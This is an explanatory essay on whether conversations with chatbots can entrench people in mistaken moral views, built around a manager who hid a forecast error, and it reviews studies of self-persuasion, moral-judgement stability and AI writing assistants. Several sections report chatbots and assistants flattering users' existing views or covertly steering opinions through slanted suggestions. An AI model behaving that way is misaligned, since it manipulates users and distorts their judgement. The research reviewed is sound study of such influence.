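# Could AI-assisted deliberation entrench users in mistaken moral conclusions?

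## AI-assisted moral deliberation and how entrenchment is measured

AI-assisted moral deliberation is reasoning about right and wrong in conversation with an AI system, either a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, or a tool designed for moral questions. It may give a person a better view of a problem, but it may also cause entrenchment, which is a rise in confidence, or in resistance to correction, that the person's reasons and evidence do not justify. Entrenchment does most harm when the view is mistaken, which raises the difficult question of what makes a moral view mistaken.

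In a hypothetical case, a manager at a consultancy discovers that a cost forecast already sent to a client contains a wrong figure, entered by a junior colleague. She corrects the figure in the next version without telling the client. That evening, feeling uneasy and about 60% certain that she acted rightly, she describes what happened to a chatbot. They talk for an hour, covering the colleague's probation period, how small the error was, the client's habit of overreacting and the manager's duty to her team. By the end, she is 90% certain that hiding the mistake was right.

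People often bring personal decisions to chatbots. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, and found that in roughly 6% of them people wanted to know what they should do in their own lives. Health accounted for 27% of these requests and careers for 26%. Ethics was one of the nine categories but not among the four largest. This ranking probably understates how much moral reasoning the conversations contain, because the researchers filed each one under its most prominent topic, and the manager's conversation could easily have been counted as a career question.

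### Kinds of tool

A general chatbot has no fixed role in moral deliberation. It may give a verdict, ask questions or simply agree, depending on its training and on what the user types. Philosophers had more definite designs in mind before chatbots worked well.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, proposed software that gives verdicts based on the user's own values. The user tells the program what she cares about or answers questions about sample cases, from which the program infers her rules. The program gathers the relevant facts, compares the options and recommends the one that best fits her values. For example, it would recommend a suitable restaurant to someone who cares about animal welfare. A user who wanted to be a good Catholic but was unsure what that required could choose a version programmed by Catholic experts. Every verdict is conditional on the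 principles the user has given or chosen. A manager who ranked loyalty to staff above candour towards clients, and acted accordingly, would presumably be told that she had done well.

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, objected that such a user does too little, since she need not understand how the verdict follows from her values and nothing in the design encourages her to question them. People are often reluctant to change their moral values, and Lara and Deckers expected them to be more reluctant still if they thought a reliable machine supported their decision. They had no experiment to support this prediction, but it is an early statement of the worry about entrenchment. Giubilini and Savulescu had already offered a partial answer. Their advisor would sometimes return verdicts that the user found hard to accept, such as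 telling a committed utilitarian to give away most of her income, and the shock would prompt her to rethink either her principles or her intuitions. This is plausible for unwelcome verdicts, but the manager's verdict is welcome, so it would not prompt her to rethink in this way.

Lara and Deckers wanted a Socratic questioner. The user gives her own answer first, and the machine then checks her factual claims, her use of vague concepts and the logic of her argument. It can also point out where she departs from common opinion, or warn her that she is short of sleep. She makes the final decision. Language models can now play this part on request. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) tested several personas for moral assistance and found the Socratic one strong on reasoning but weak on emotional attunement. It therefore recommends using the Socratic persona only when users ask to explore their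 values, which would leave out most people who, like the manager, have come for reassurance.

Other tools present the other side. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype that confronts a user with a coherent opposing view.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, sort moral advisors by how the user learns from them. If a friend tells you it is raining and you take his word for it, you have deferred to him. If he points at the window and you look, you have seen for yourself, and it hardly matters whether he is trustworthy. An "authority machine" invites users to defer to it, while an "inspiration machine" helps them see for themselves. They think Socratic designs are the most likely to inspire users in this way. Still, a user can treat a leading question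 as a verdict or question a verdict she is given, so a tool's design does not determine how a given person will use it.

### When is a moral conclusion mistaken?

Philosophers disagree about what moral claims are. Realists hold that some of them are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Others hold that moral claims express attitudes, or that their truth varies from one culture to another. Experimenters do not need to wait for this debate to end, because most of the parties would recognise some ways that a conclusion can go wrong.

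The plainest way for a moral conclusion to go wrong is to rest on a false factual claim. Facts cannot fully verify a moral judgement, as Lara and Deckers note, but they can refute one whose factual premises are false. The manager believes that the client lost nothing. If the client in fact used the wrong figure to turn down a cheaper supplier, the manager loses the main reason for her conclusion. The conclusion might still be right, since she may have other reasons for it, such as the colleague's job, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion. If all her facts are correct, checking them reveals no mistake, though two managers could agree on every fact and still disagree about what they owe a client.

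A conclusion can also contradict the person's other judgements. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, point out that incompatible judgements about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct, in a sense of "correct" that does not require full moral realism. Suppose the manager thinks she does not owe her client the truth, but last year she called a supplier dishonest for hiding a fault from her. Unless she can name a relevant difference between the cases, she has to give up at least one of these judgements. She could admit that she owed the client the truth, or she could decide that the supplier did nothing wrong. Philosophers call it reflective equilibrium when a person has adjusted her principles and particular judgements until they fit, but she can reach that state with terrible views. Giubilini and Savulescu concede that their advisor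 would work as well for a psychopath as for a saint. They therefore go beyond coherence by adding "moral filters", basic limits that a panel of experts would help to set.

The same difficulty affects attempts to measure harm by a user's own values. Anthropic's study of how conversations with Claude might disempower people included cases where someone's value judgements shift away from the values they actually hold. This criterion guards against a chatbot imposing its values on the manager. Read strictly, though, it would also count a conversation as harmful if it persuaded a callous manager to stop being callous.

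The manager's conclusion can also be compared with the judgement she would make if she were better informed and thinking clearly. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, name ignorance, confusion and bias as sources of moral error, so one can ask whether she would still approve after hearing the client's side, or if she disliked the colleague. People sometimes revise a view when they have to examine it. In interviews about who should receive a donated kidney, reported in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants mattered when the interviewer asked for their reasons. But nobody can observe the better-informed manager. An experimenter can only give the real one more information, and her answer may then depend on which facts came first or who supplied them. Even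 full information might not change the mind of someone who cares little about clients.

Finally, a researcher can ask judges who have nothing at stake. The philosopher Roderick Firth imagined an ideal observer who knows all the non-moral facts, can keep them all in mind at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Critics replied that nobody fits this description, and that a judge without emotions might miss part of what morality is about. A researcher would have to settle for a panel, perhaps of people who have worked on both sides of consulting contracts and have never met the manager. If nearly all of them condemned the concealment, that would be a good reason to think her wrong, but not a conclusive one, because panels share the opinions of their time. Lara and Deckers recall the views about slavery and the role of women that were widespread in the nineteenth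 century, and a well-informed panel of that period might have approved of them. Panel members also disagree with each other. An MIT project on driverless cars, which Lara and Deckers discuss, surveyed over two million people and found that moral judgements varied significantly between cultural traditions.

For the manager I would start with the facts, since a phone call might settle them.

If they turn out as she believed, the case for calling her mistaken depends on the other tests agreeing, and in many real disputes they will not. Entrenchment is a separate matter, because she could have been right to keep quiet and still hold that view with far more confidence than an hour of one-sided talk can support.

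### Four outcomes, and why none is enough

Researchers mostly measure four things, including certainty and extremity. Certainty is how sure a person is that her view is correct. Extremity is how far the view lies from the midpoint of a rating scale. A view can be high on one and low on the other. For example, the manager might be completely certain that hiding the mistake was only slightly justified. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had not asked their participants about confidence. They looked instead at whether ratings became more extreme, and they conceded that an extreme rating is not always a confident one.

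A researcher can measure response to a counterargument by giving the manager a good case for telling the client and recording whether her judgement changes. Asking her again later measures persistence. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) measured moral judgements straight after a chat and again 14 to 16 days later, using neutral conversations about other scenarios as the comparison. The delay helps because people may go along with a chatbot temporarily or try to please the experimenter. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also tests whether influence lasts for weeks, and whether it affects real decisions as well as abstract dilemmas.

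Certainty alone is a poor measure of entrenchment, because good reasoning should raise it too. If the manager had phoned the client and learned that nobody had used the figure, she would have had good reason to be more confident. On factual questions, researchers can compare confidence with an answer key. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants began the final trials 90% confident and 50% accurate, an accuracy the researchers had produced through their choice of questions. After a conversation with a persuader, participants were 78% confident and 61% accurate, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy from 40 points to 17. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that a chatbot's default behaviour raised people's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth. A reader could not tell from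 the confidence scores alone which group had learned something, and moral questions have no answer key to check those scores against.

The extremity of a person's views is no better as a measure of entrenchment. Some researchers have counted it a success when a chatbot moves people towards the middle of a scale. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues object that a person who goes from 7 to 4 on a question about immigration may have reconsidered, but may also have grown tired, given in to social pressure or deferred to a chatbot that sounded authoritative. The midpoint is also not necessarily right, because someone who moved from firmly opposing slavery to being neutral about it would hold a worse view than before.

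Resistance to a counterargument seems closer to what entrenchment means, but a person may resist because the argument is weak or because she has already answered it. Giving way is also ambiguous. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish changing one's mind because of the reasons offered from changing it because of who offers them, and a two-point shift in a rating could reflect either. A well-founded change of mind ought to last, but a badly founded one may last too, so persistence does not distinguish them.

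A mismatch between these measures and the quality of the reasons is better evidence of entrenchment. If the manager's certainty rises as much after poor arguments as after good ones, or doesn't change when the fact it was based on turns out to be false, then something other than the reasons is sustaining it. Testing for this requires an experiment in which the researcher controls what people hear.

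*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical way to look for unjustified changes in belief when the right answer is unknown. It relies on a property of rational (Bayesian) belief. A person's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs she might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to end up with each. Suppose the manager is 60% certain, and an honest inquiry would either raise her certainty to 80% or lower it to 20%. She must then give the rise a two-thirds chance and the fall a one-third chance, since two-thirds of 80 plus one-third of 20 is 60. If she can tell before opening the chat that it will make her more certain, the chat is not working as evidence.

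To score this, He and colleagues ask many questions and record the belief before reasoning, *b*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the change afterwards, Δ*b*. They fit the line Δ*b* = β₁*b* + β₀ + ε, where the slope β₁ is the score and ε is the error term. If updating is rational, the slope should be zero. A positive slope indicates that beliefs that start high tend to rise further and those that start low tend to fall. The researchers tested language models reasoning by themselves, not people, and found that predictable updating was widespread. On questions with known answers, higher scores were associated with lower accuracy.

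The score would not be enough on its own to measure entrenchment in human users. A person who ignored every argument would show no change, which gives a slope of zero, so the score would not identify even the most stubborn user as entrenched. Ordinary fluctuation can also hide entrenchment. A rating that happened to be high on Monday will tend to be lower by Friday, which pulls the slope down. To correct for this, a researcher has to know how much moral judgements vary when nobody is trying to change them.

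### How much moral judgements change by themselves

People's moral judgments can change a good deal within about a week. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people to judge six sacrificial dilemmas, in which an agent can save several people by causing the death of one, and then to judge them again 6 to 8 days later. Participants used a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". On average across the dilemmas, 49% gave a different rating the second time, and the typical change was nearly two points. On average, 14% crossed the midpoint, switching from saying that the agent should act to saying that the agent should not, or the reverse. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66.

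Most of these people do not seem to have thought their answers over. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of them back for a third round, reasoning that a change of mind based on reasons should last. Participants who had shifted between the first two rounds were more likely than others to shift again. Only 16% reported changing their mind about any dilemma through thought or discussion, and these participants accounted for about a sixth of the rating shifts. People are poor at reporting their own reasoning, so the true share could be higher. Growing confidence does not explain the shifts either. Among changes that stayed on one side of the midpoint, 45% were towards the extreme, close to what chance would give.

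Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about dilemmas were about as stable as responses to the general moral statements in two standard questionnaires, which suggests that judgments don't change only because the dilemmas are far-fetched and deliberately hard. Studies of kidney allocation, a more realistic subject, have had similar results. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) followed groups of 30 and 82 people over as many as ten sessions in two weeks, repeating some of the cases each time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Each session contained 60 choices between two hypothetical patients, and six of the choices came up twice in every session. Participants changed their answer to the same choice 6 to 20% of the time, more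 often when the case was hard. Some seemed to have simplified how they decided by considering fewer features of the patients, while others just fluctuated.

The manager's case is hard because loyalty conflicts with candour, so her answer might well have been different a week later without any chatbot. An experiment on AI-assisted deliberation therefore needs a comparison group that answers twice with no relevant conversation in between. If 20% of users cross the midpoint after a chat, the baseline from the dilemmas suggests that about 14% would have done so anyway. A conversation might also leave people's answers steadier than those of the comparison group, with hardly anyone crossing the midpoint. That steadiness could come from better understanding or from entrenchment. To find out which, the researcher would have to give these users a good reason to change their minds and see whether they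 do.

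## How arguing for a view makes people surer of it

A chatbot can entrench a user in her view just by asking for her reasons, without arguing for anything itself. Self-persuasion occurs when producing arguments for a position changes a person's own view. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, mostly without computers.

Suppose the chatbot asks the consultancy manager why it felt right to protect her colleague. The question asks only for reasons in favour, so she searches her memory for things that support what she did. Several come to mind, and she types the ones she finds most convincing. No outside persuader could tailor a message so well, because nobody else knows which arguments move her. She treats these reasons as her own, since she came up with them. *Quick question or intensive inquiry* (Loman, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) points out that people are less inclined to check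 and correct thoughts they have produced themselves than information from outside. An outside attempt to persuade can also make people resist in order to protect their freedom to choose, but here the manager has nobody to resist. She ends up with a list of good reasons for concealment and no comparable list for telling the client.

She may have reasoned well at every step, and every reason on her list may be true and relevant. If she makes a mistake, it is judging the strength of the case by the length of the list, which partly depends on where she looked.

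Irving Janis and Bert King reported the original experiment in *The Influence of Role Playing on Opinion Change* (1954). Students took turns giving an informal talk from a prepared outline, such as one arguing that many cinemas would soon close, while others listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further towards the conclusion than the listeners, although both had encountered the same material. Janis and King suspected that improvising caused the difference. In a follow-up experiment two years later, students who improvised a talk after reading a script changed their opinions more than students who read the script aloud. The opinions were forecasts rather than moral views, but the comparison between speaking and listening became the model for later work.

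### Debaters assigned a side at random

Outside the laboratory, people usually argue for what they already believe, so it is hard to tell whether arguing changed their views. Competitive debating avoids this problem because the organisers assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The debaters argued over 19 motions, including whether to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. They learned their side, prepared for 15 minutes without doing any research, and answered one survey just before the first speech and another after the hour-long debate.

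The surveys asked debaters how likely it was that certain factual statements were true, each of which would help one side's case if true. On the free-movement motion, for example, one statement gave the share of UK citizens who thought Europe's passport-free zone did their country more harm than good. Debaters also estimated the chance that the side proposing the motion would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. The researchers called this estimate confidence, and excluded the debater's own room so that belief in their own skill would not affect it. A third question asked debaters to divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

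Before anyone had spoken, the two sides' factual beliefs already differed by about 7 percentage points and their confidence by about 6, with each side leaning towards the case it had to make. The charity question showed no clear difference yet. Sides were assigned at random, so being on one of them was no evidence about the facts. Debaters had roughly a 65% chance of winning the prize for accuracy, against 69% for adjudicators, who answered the same questions without having a side to defend. This suggests that the bias lowered debaters' chances, though adjudicators may simply know more.

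Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the effect to how debaters prepared. Debaters spent that time collecting arguments for their own side, then failed to allow for how one-sided those arguments were. The manager may have made the same mistake. The debaters' shift also fits the definition of entrenchment, because the arguments they found did not fully justify it.

An hour of listening to the other side did not clearly undo this, though the debaters did take in opposing arguments. At the two online tournaments, the average number they could list for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The gap in factual beliefs was about 7 points before the debate and 5 after, a drop small enough to be chance. The researchers measured confidence after the debate only at the online tournaments, where the gap was about 8 points, compared with 7 beforehand. The charity choices now differed slightly as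 well. In a final survey on the second day of the online tournaments, 80% of the effect on factual beliefs remained.

Debaters' factual beliefs had also leaned towards their own politics, but the same hour of debate reduced this lean from nearly 5 points to about 1.4. Many debaters had been arguing against their own politics, while all of them had kept arguing for their assigned side. A person can therefore learn from good counterarguments even as defending a position keeps her attached to it.

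Offering more money for accuracy did not clearly help either. At the online tournaments, the researchers offered either 5 or 50 euros for accuracy. The larger prize did not narrow the gap in factual beliefs. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to about 5, but the estimate was so imprecise that the fall could be due to chance. The published abstract describes self-persuasion as robust to the tenfold increase, which is fair for factual beliefs, but the evidence on confidence is inconclusive.

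Experience helped on only one measure. More experienced debaters showed about half as much self-persuasion in their factual beliefs, but just as much in their confidence. When adjudicators were asked to predict the confidence gap at the online tournaments, they came within a point of the actual gap. People in the debating world evidently know about the bias but still show it.

These effects were modest, averaging about a fifth of the size found in laboratory studies, and they varied considerably between motions. The confidence measure also differs from certainty as defined earlier, because a debater might think a case is easy to win without thinking it is right. The results on factual beliefs are harder to dismiss, because debaters earned more for accurate answers.

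### Producing reasons and receiving them

A chatbot can ask the manager for reasons or give her some. If self-persuasion works because the reasons are a person's own, asking should have the larger effect. Barbara Müller and colleagues found some support for this in *Tell Me Why* (2009), where smokers who came up with their own arguments for quitting smoked less in the short term than smokers who were given arguments.

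*Convince Yourself to Do the Right Thing* (Lemmen, Keizer and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea at a Dutch zoo where squirrel monkeys roam among the visitors, who are not allowed to lure them. Before entering, visitors passed three signs with arguments for the rule, one sign reading "Why should you not lure the monkeys?", all four signs, or none. Observers dressed as visitors then watched 2,264 people. With no signs, 17% lured a monkey. The arguments alone cut this to 7%, as did the question alone. With all four signs, 11% lured a monkey, so combining supplied reasons with self-generated ones seems to have worked slightly less well than either alone.

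A questionnaire given to 350 visitors as they left came a little closer to measuring moral conviction. It asked them to rate the importance of the rule on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.63 among those who had seen no signs, 5.85 among those who had read the arguments and 6.05 among those who had seen the question. Only the question group's rating was significantly higher than that of the group that saw no signs. The question and argument groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the result does not show that self-generated reasons have a stronger effect than reasons people read.

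Whether writing arguments persuades people more than reading them may depend on how much control they feel. In *Re-Examining the Agentic Shift* (2015), Damen, Müller and colleagues had 120 students press keys that either reliably produced a tone or seemed to have little to do with it. The students then spent two minutes either reading reasons to keep their city clean or writing their own. Overall, neither method did better. But among students who had just felt in control, those who wrote reasons supported cleanliness more strongly than those who read them (8.26 against 7.24 on an 11-point scale), and 48% of the writers volunteered for a campus clean-up, compared with 10% of the readers. Among those who had felt little control, reading did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

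Other attempts have failed. Loman and colleagues used a poster in a laboratory bar to either ask 149 drinkers why they should drink less or tell them to drink less. Neither version affected how much beer they drank. The test was weak because 44% of the people in the poster groups did not remember seeing a poster. But Loman and colleagues also warn that most earlier studies of self-persuasion through posters and similar messages were too small to be conclusive.

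So coming up with reasons can persuade people, but there is little evidence that it persuades them more than reading good reasons does. A chatbot that gives the manager arguments may be no safer than one that prompts her to come up with her own.

### Thinking without being asked to argue

The manager had probably begun to justify herself before she opened the chat. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people two-choice general-knowledge questions and had them estimate the chance that each answer was right. People were overconfident, as they usually are on such tasks. In one experiment, some participants also wrote a reason for their answer, while others wrote a reason against it. Writing a reason against the answer made people's confidence more accurate, and this finding contributed to later advice to consider the opposite. Writing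 a reason for the answer made no difference to their confidence.

That null result counts against the simple worry that a chatbot makes people surer whenever it asks for their reasons, because the participants who wrote supporting reasons did not become more overconfident. The most likely explanation is that they had already been collecting support for their answers, so being asked for more changed little. This might also explain why the debaters behaved differently, since they had only just been assigned a side and had not yet looked for reasons to support it. If so, a chatbot that asks the manager "why?" adds little when she only repeats what she told herself on the way home. The risk is greater if the conversation leads her to new reasons that all support one side.

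The psychologist Abraham Tesser showed that thinking about something can change people's attitude to it, even when nobody asks them for an argument. In a 1973 experiment he ran with Orville Sadler, participants met a partner who seemed either likeable or unpleasant. Some then thought briefly about the partner, while others did a distracting task. Those who thought about the partner liked the likeable one more, and the unpleasant one less, than the distracted participants did, although they had learned nothing new. In later experiments, attitudes to social issues also grew more extreme the longer people thought about them, at least over a few minutes.

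Tesser attributed the effect to the organised beliefs people use to think about a subject. These beliefs bring to mind further thoughts that fit them and help people reinterpret thoughts that don't. If the manager thinks her client is unreasonable, a polite email from him can start to look like a tactic. The effect depends on already having such beliefs, so it should be weaker for a question that is new to her.

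Tesser measured how extreme people's views were, not how certain people were of them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recorded shifts in people's views from week to week, but the views did not tend to become more extreme. A few minutes of concentrated thought may polarise a view even if a week of ordinary life does not.

### Defending an answer one did not give

In all these experiments people knew which view they were defending. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly changed the views people appeared to hold. They gave 160 people in Sweden a paper survey of moral opinions. One statement was about whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. When a participant turned the page, a hidden strip of paper stuck to the survey and reversed the meaning of two statements, but the original ratings stayed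 in place. Someone who had opposed email surveillance now appeared to have supported it.

The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers. About half argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier, and 69% missed at least one of the two reversals. Failing to notice such a reversal is called choice blindness. Some participants may have noticed and been too polite to object, but politeness does not so easily explain a fluent defence of the opposite view.

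People may defend a view fluently without adopting it. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues tested whether their opinions change. They secretly altered some of the answers that 140 people gave on political issues and had everyone check the altered answers. Half the participants also had to give reasons for them. Participants corrected only about half the alterations. When they rated the same issues again a week later, both groups had shifted towards the altered answers, but the shift was considerably larger among those who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

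This is the clearest evidence that arguing has an effect of its own. Both groups had seen the false answers, so a wish to be consistent with them could have shifted views in either, but the group that explained the answers shifted more. The effect differs from belief perseverance, in which a person keeps a belief after learning that its basis was false, because these participants had not yet learned about the trick.

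Chatbots often restate a user's answers, though they do not usually swap them for different ones. If the manager types that she did not want to ruin a junior's probation over one number, the chatbot might reply that she clearly puts loyalty to her team before candour with clients, which she had not said. If she lets this pass and the chatbot asks her to say more, she could end up defending a principle she never held. This is an inference from experiments with paper and political surveys. In a written chat, she can at least scroll up and check what she wrote.

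### When reasons are hard to find

Asking people for more reasons does not always strengthen their view. In *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1991), Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively. Those asked for twelve came up with more examples but afterwards rated themselves as less assertive than those asked for six. They seem to have taken the difficulty of finding twelve examples as a sign that they were not very assertive. The pattern no longer held when the researchers gave people another explanation for the difficulty, that background music affected their recall.

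Arguments work in a similar way. Zakary Tormala, Richard Petty and Pablo Briñol (2002) had students list either a few or many arguments for a proposed university exam. Students who listed a few were more favourable to the exam and more confident in their thoughts. Long reflection might also weaken self-persuasion because, according to Loman and colleagues, people who keep thinking eventually arrive at counterarguments.

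When a person reasons alone, the difficulty of finding more reasons is therefore a rough check on their confidence. The manager might easily think of three reasons for keeping quiet, struggle to find a fourth, and begin to wonder whether her case is as good as it felt.

If she asks a chatbot for ten reasons, she can have them within seconds, each better phrased than her own, so she need not get stuck. Presumably this removes the difficulty that would otherwise have lowered her confidence, though that is an inference, not an experimental finding. The experiment with music gives it some support, because the result there depended on how people interpreted their effort, and a user who makes no effort has none to interpret.

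This argument has limits, because difficulty is a crude sign of a weak case. The manager may struggle because she is tired, and Schwarz and colleagues created the difficulty by choosing how many examples to ask for, so it revealed nothing about how assertive anyone was. Supplying reasons also does not always make thinking feel easier. Visitors to the Dutch zoo who read three arguments before seeing the question found it no easier to answer than those who saw only the question. However, they still had to answer it themselves, whereas a chatbot user does not. The manager could also discount the ease by remembering that the chatbot would have written ten reasons for telling the client just as quickly, but the experiments on writing assistants suggest that many people do not do this.

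### Arguments written with an AI

In much AI-assisted writing, a person partly produces her reasons and partly receives them. She starts a sentence, the software offers an ending, and she accepts it, edits it or ignores it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on how this affects opinions, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. The assistant was based on GPT-3, an OpenAI model long since replaced by newer ones.

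People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue for the assistant's side in any given sentence. Their opinions also shifted, but less. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unassisted group. The critical assistant had an effect of similar size in the opposite direction.

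Laziness does not fully explain this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant. Those who hurried were more affected, but even those who spent four to six minutes wrote posts that clearly favoured the assistant's side. The slant was present from the first sentence rather than building up gradually, which Jakesch and colleagues take as a sign that good arguments alone were not persuading people. However, they did not measure participants' opinions beforehand and only asked about them afterwards.

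*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some had an AI assistant that favoured testing, and some read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments before they began. On a five-point scale, the assisted group's opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's side than the unassisted group's. The assistant also shifted opinions more than the list did.

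This comparison bears on whether jointly written arguments persuade people as their own arguments do. Both groups had access to the argument for one side, but the people who encountered it while writing their own text changed their opinions more. The result resembles Janis and King's finding that speakers changed their opinions more than listeners, except that here software supplied part of the text. But authorship cannot be the whole explanation, because opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of assisted writers who accepted no suggestions.

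Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Reactive Writers*. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared a couple of seconds after writers paused, often before they had worked out what they thought. The writers then stopped looking for ideas and judged the one on the screen. Even if they rejected the wording, the topic could stay with them. Topics in the suggestions tended to turn up in the finished essays, even after Bhat and colleagues accounted for text that the writers had accepted directly. In effect, the suggestions replaced part of the memory search with which self-persuasion begins.

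The writers still felt fully in control, since they could change anything. In the experiment on city cleanliness, self-generated reasons had worked best for people who felt in control. If the two findings combine, a suggestion that a writer has reworked might influence her as much as her own idea. This is conjecture, because Damen and colleagues varied control over tones, not over an essay.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also tested warnings in a second experiment. They measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The first two are plainly moral questions. Assisted writers' opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, but the unassisted group's did not. The researchers told some participants before they wrote, and others straight afterwards, that the assistant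 was biased, but neither message reduced the shift.

The researchers had expected the warnings to work, because similar ones have helped people resist misinformation. The failure makes more sense if the assistant works by steering what people think about while they write, because a warning that the suggestions are one-sided does not bring to mind the reasons they leave out. Most participants also saw nothing to guard against, since about three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

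In these experiments, the researchers picked the side the assistant argued for, and the main results concern which way people leaned, not how certain they were. A chatbot that follows the user's lead would push her towards the view she already holds, and this might be harder to notice. In the experiment about social media, people accepted more suggestions when the assistant argued for their own opinion. Only 10% of them thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of people whose opinion it argued against. A survey of opinions can't show whether agreeable suggestions also make people more certain.

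Experts can also lose track of whose reasons they are giving. In a trial from October 2026, described in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), 50 specialists in data analysis worked with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. At four points, a coin flip decided which of two defensible methods the agent would favour. The specialists chose that method 86% of the time. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. If someone asks the manager next week why she kept quiet, she may repeat the chatbot's reasons in the same way, and she would then be arguing for her side again.

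## Why further reasoning often leaves a first moral judgement in place

By next week, the manager will also remember that she spent an hour on the question. People tend to hold an opinion more firmly when they have put effort into it. That is often justified, but in her case it depends on how she used the hour.

### What effort adds

In the standard account, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s, people sometimes form an opinion by weighing what a message says and sometimes by a shortcut, such as trusting an expert. Both routes can lead to the same opinion, but people who weighed the content usually keep it for longer and give it up less easily. In 1992, for example, Curtis Haugtvedt and Petty compared people who enjoy thinking with people who avoid it. A message about the safety of a food additive persuaded both groups, but when a second message argued the opposite,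 the people who enjoy thinking changed their minds less.

There are good reasons for thought to have this effect. Someone who has thought about a question knows more about it, and her beliefs about it fit together better. If she has already answered an objection, she need not change her mind when she hears it again. But her knowledge can also become one-sided. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in *Attitudes*, give the example of a strong attitude that rests on many associations, most of which point the same way. The manager would have such an attitude whether she had spent an hour investigating the case and found that the facts favoured her or had spent it collecting excuses.

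Tormala and Rucker add that people often forget much of the information behind an attitude once they have formed it. The manager might forget that her view depended on the client having lost nothing. If the client mentions in spring that the wrong figure led him to turn down a cheaper bid, she could feel sorry for him without noticing that her main reason no longer holds.

Barden and Petty (2008) found a weaker reason why people hold firmly to an opinion. Believing that they have thought hard about it makes them more certain, beyond any effect of the thinking itself, because they assume that a carefully considered opinion is more likely to be sound. *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of the field, accordingly treats an attitude's actual properties and its holder's beliefs about the attitude as separately worth measuring.

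The assumption does little harm when people can judge their own effort, but a long chat makes that harder. The manager has read several thousand words, most of which the chatbot wrote, and she could easily count its work as hers.

It is less clear whether believing one has thought hard also makes a person harder to persuade. Isaac Lindenberger studied actual and perceived thought together in a thesis and found no clear evidence that each adds to resistance, though the manipulations may have been too weak to show it. Certainty does not always produce resistance either. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) reports three experiments in which greater certainty made people with one-sided attitudes harder to persuade but people with mixed attitudes easier to persuade. The manager felt uneasy when she opened the chat, so her attitude was probably mixed. If the conversation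 both removed her unease and raised her certainty, she will be harder to correct than if it had done only one.

Her confidence is justified only if the effort behind it could have left her less sure. A phone call to the client might have done that. An hour spent gathering points for her own side could hardly have lowered her confidence, and remembering that hour gives her no evidence about the client.

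### What the word "moral" adds

The psychologist Linda Skitka and others study moral conviction, the sense that an opinion reflects one's basic beliefs about right and wrong. Researchers measure it by asking people directly. In *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, participants rated how much their position on an issue such as gun control was connected to their beliefs about fundamental right and wrong and, in separate questions, how certain they were. A person can be certain of an opinion without holding it as a moral conviction. For example, the manager may be completely certain that her firm should buy better spreadsheet software without thinking it a moral matter.

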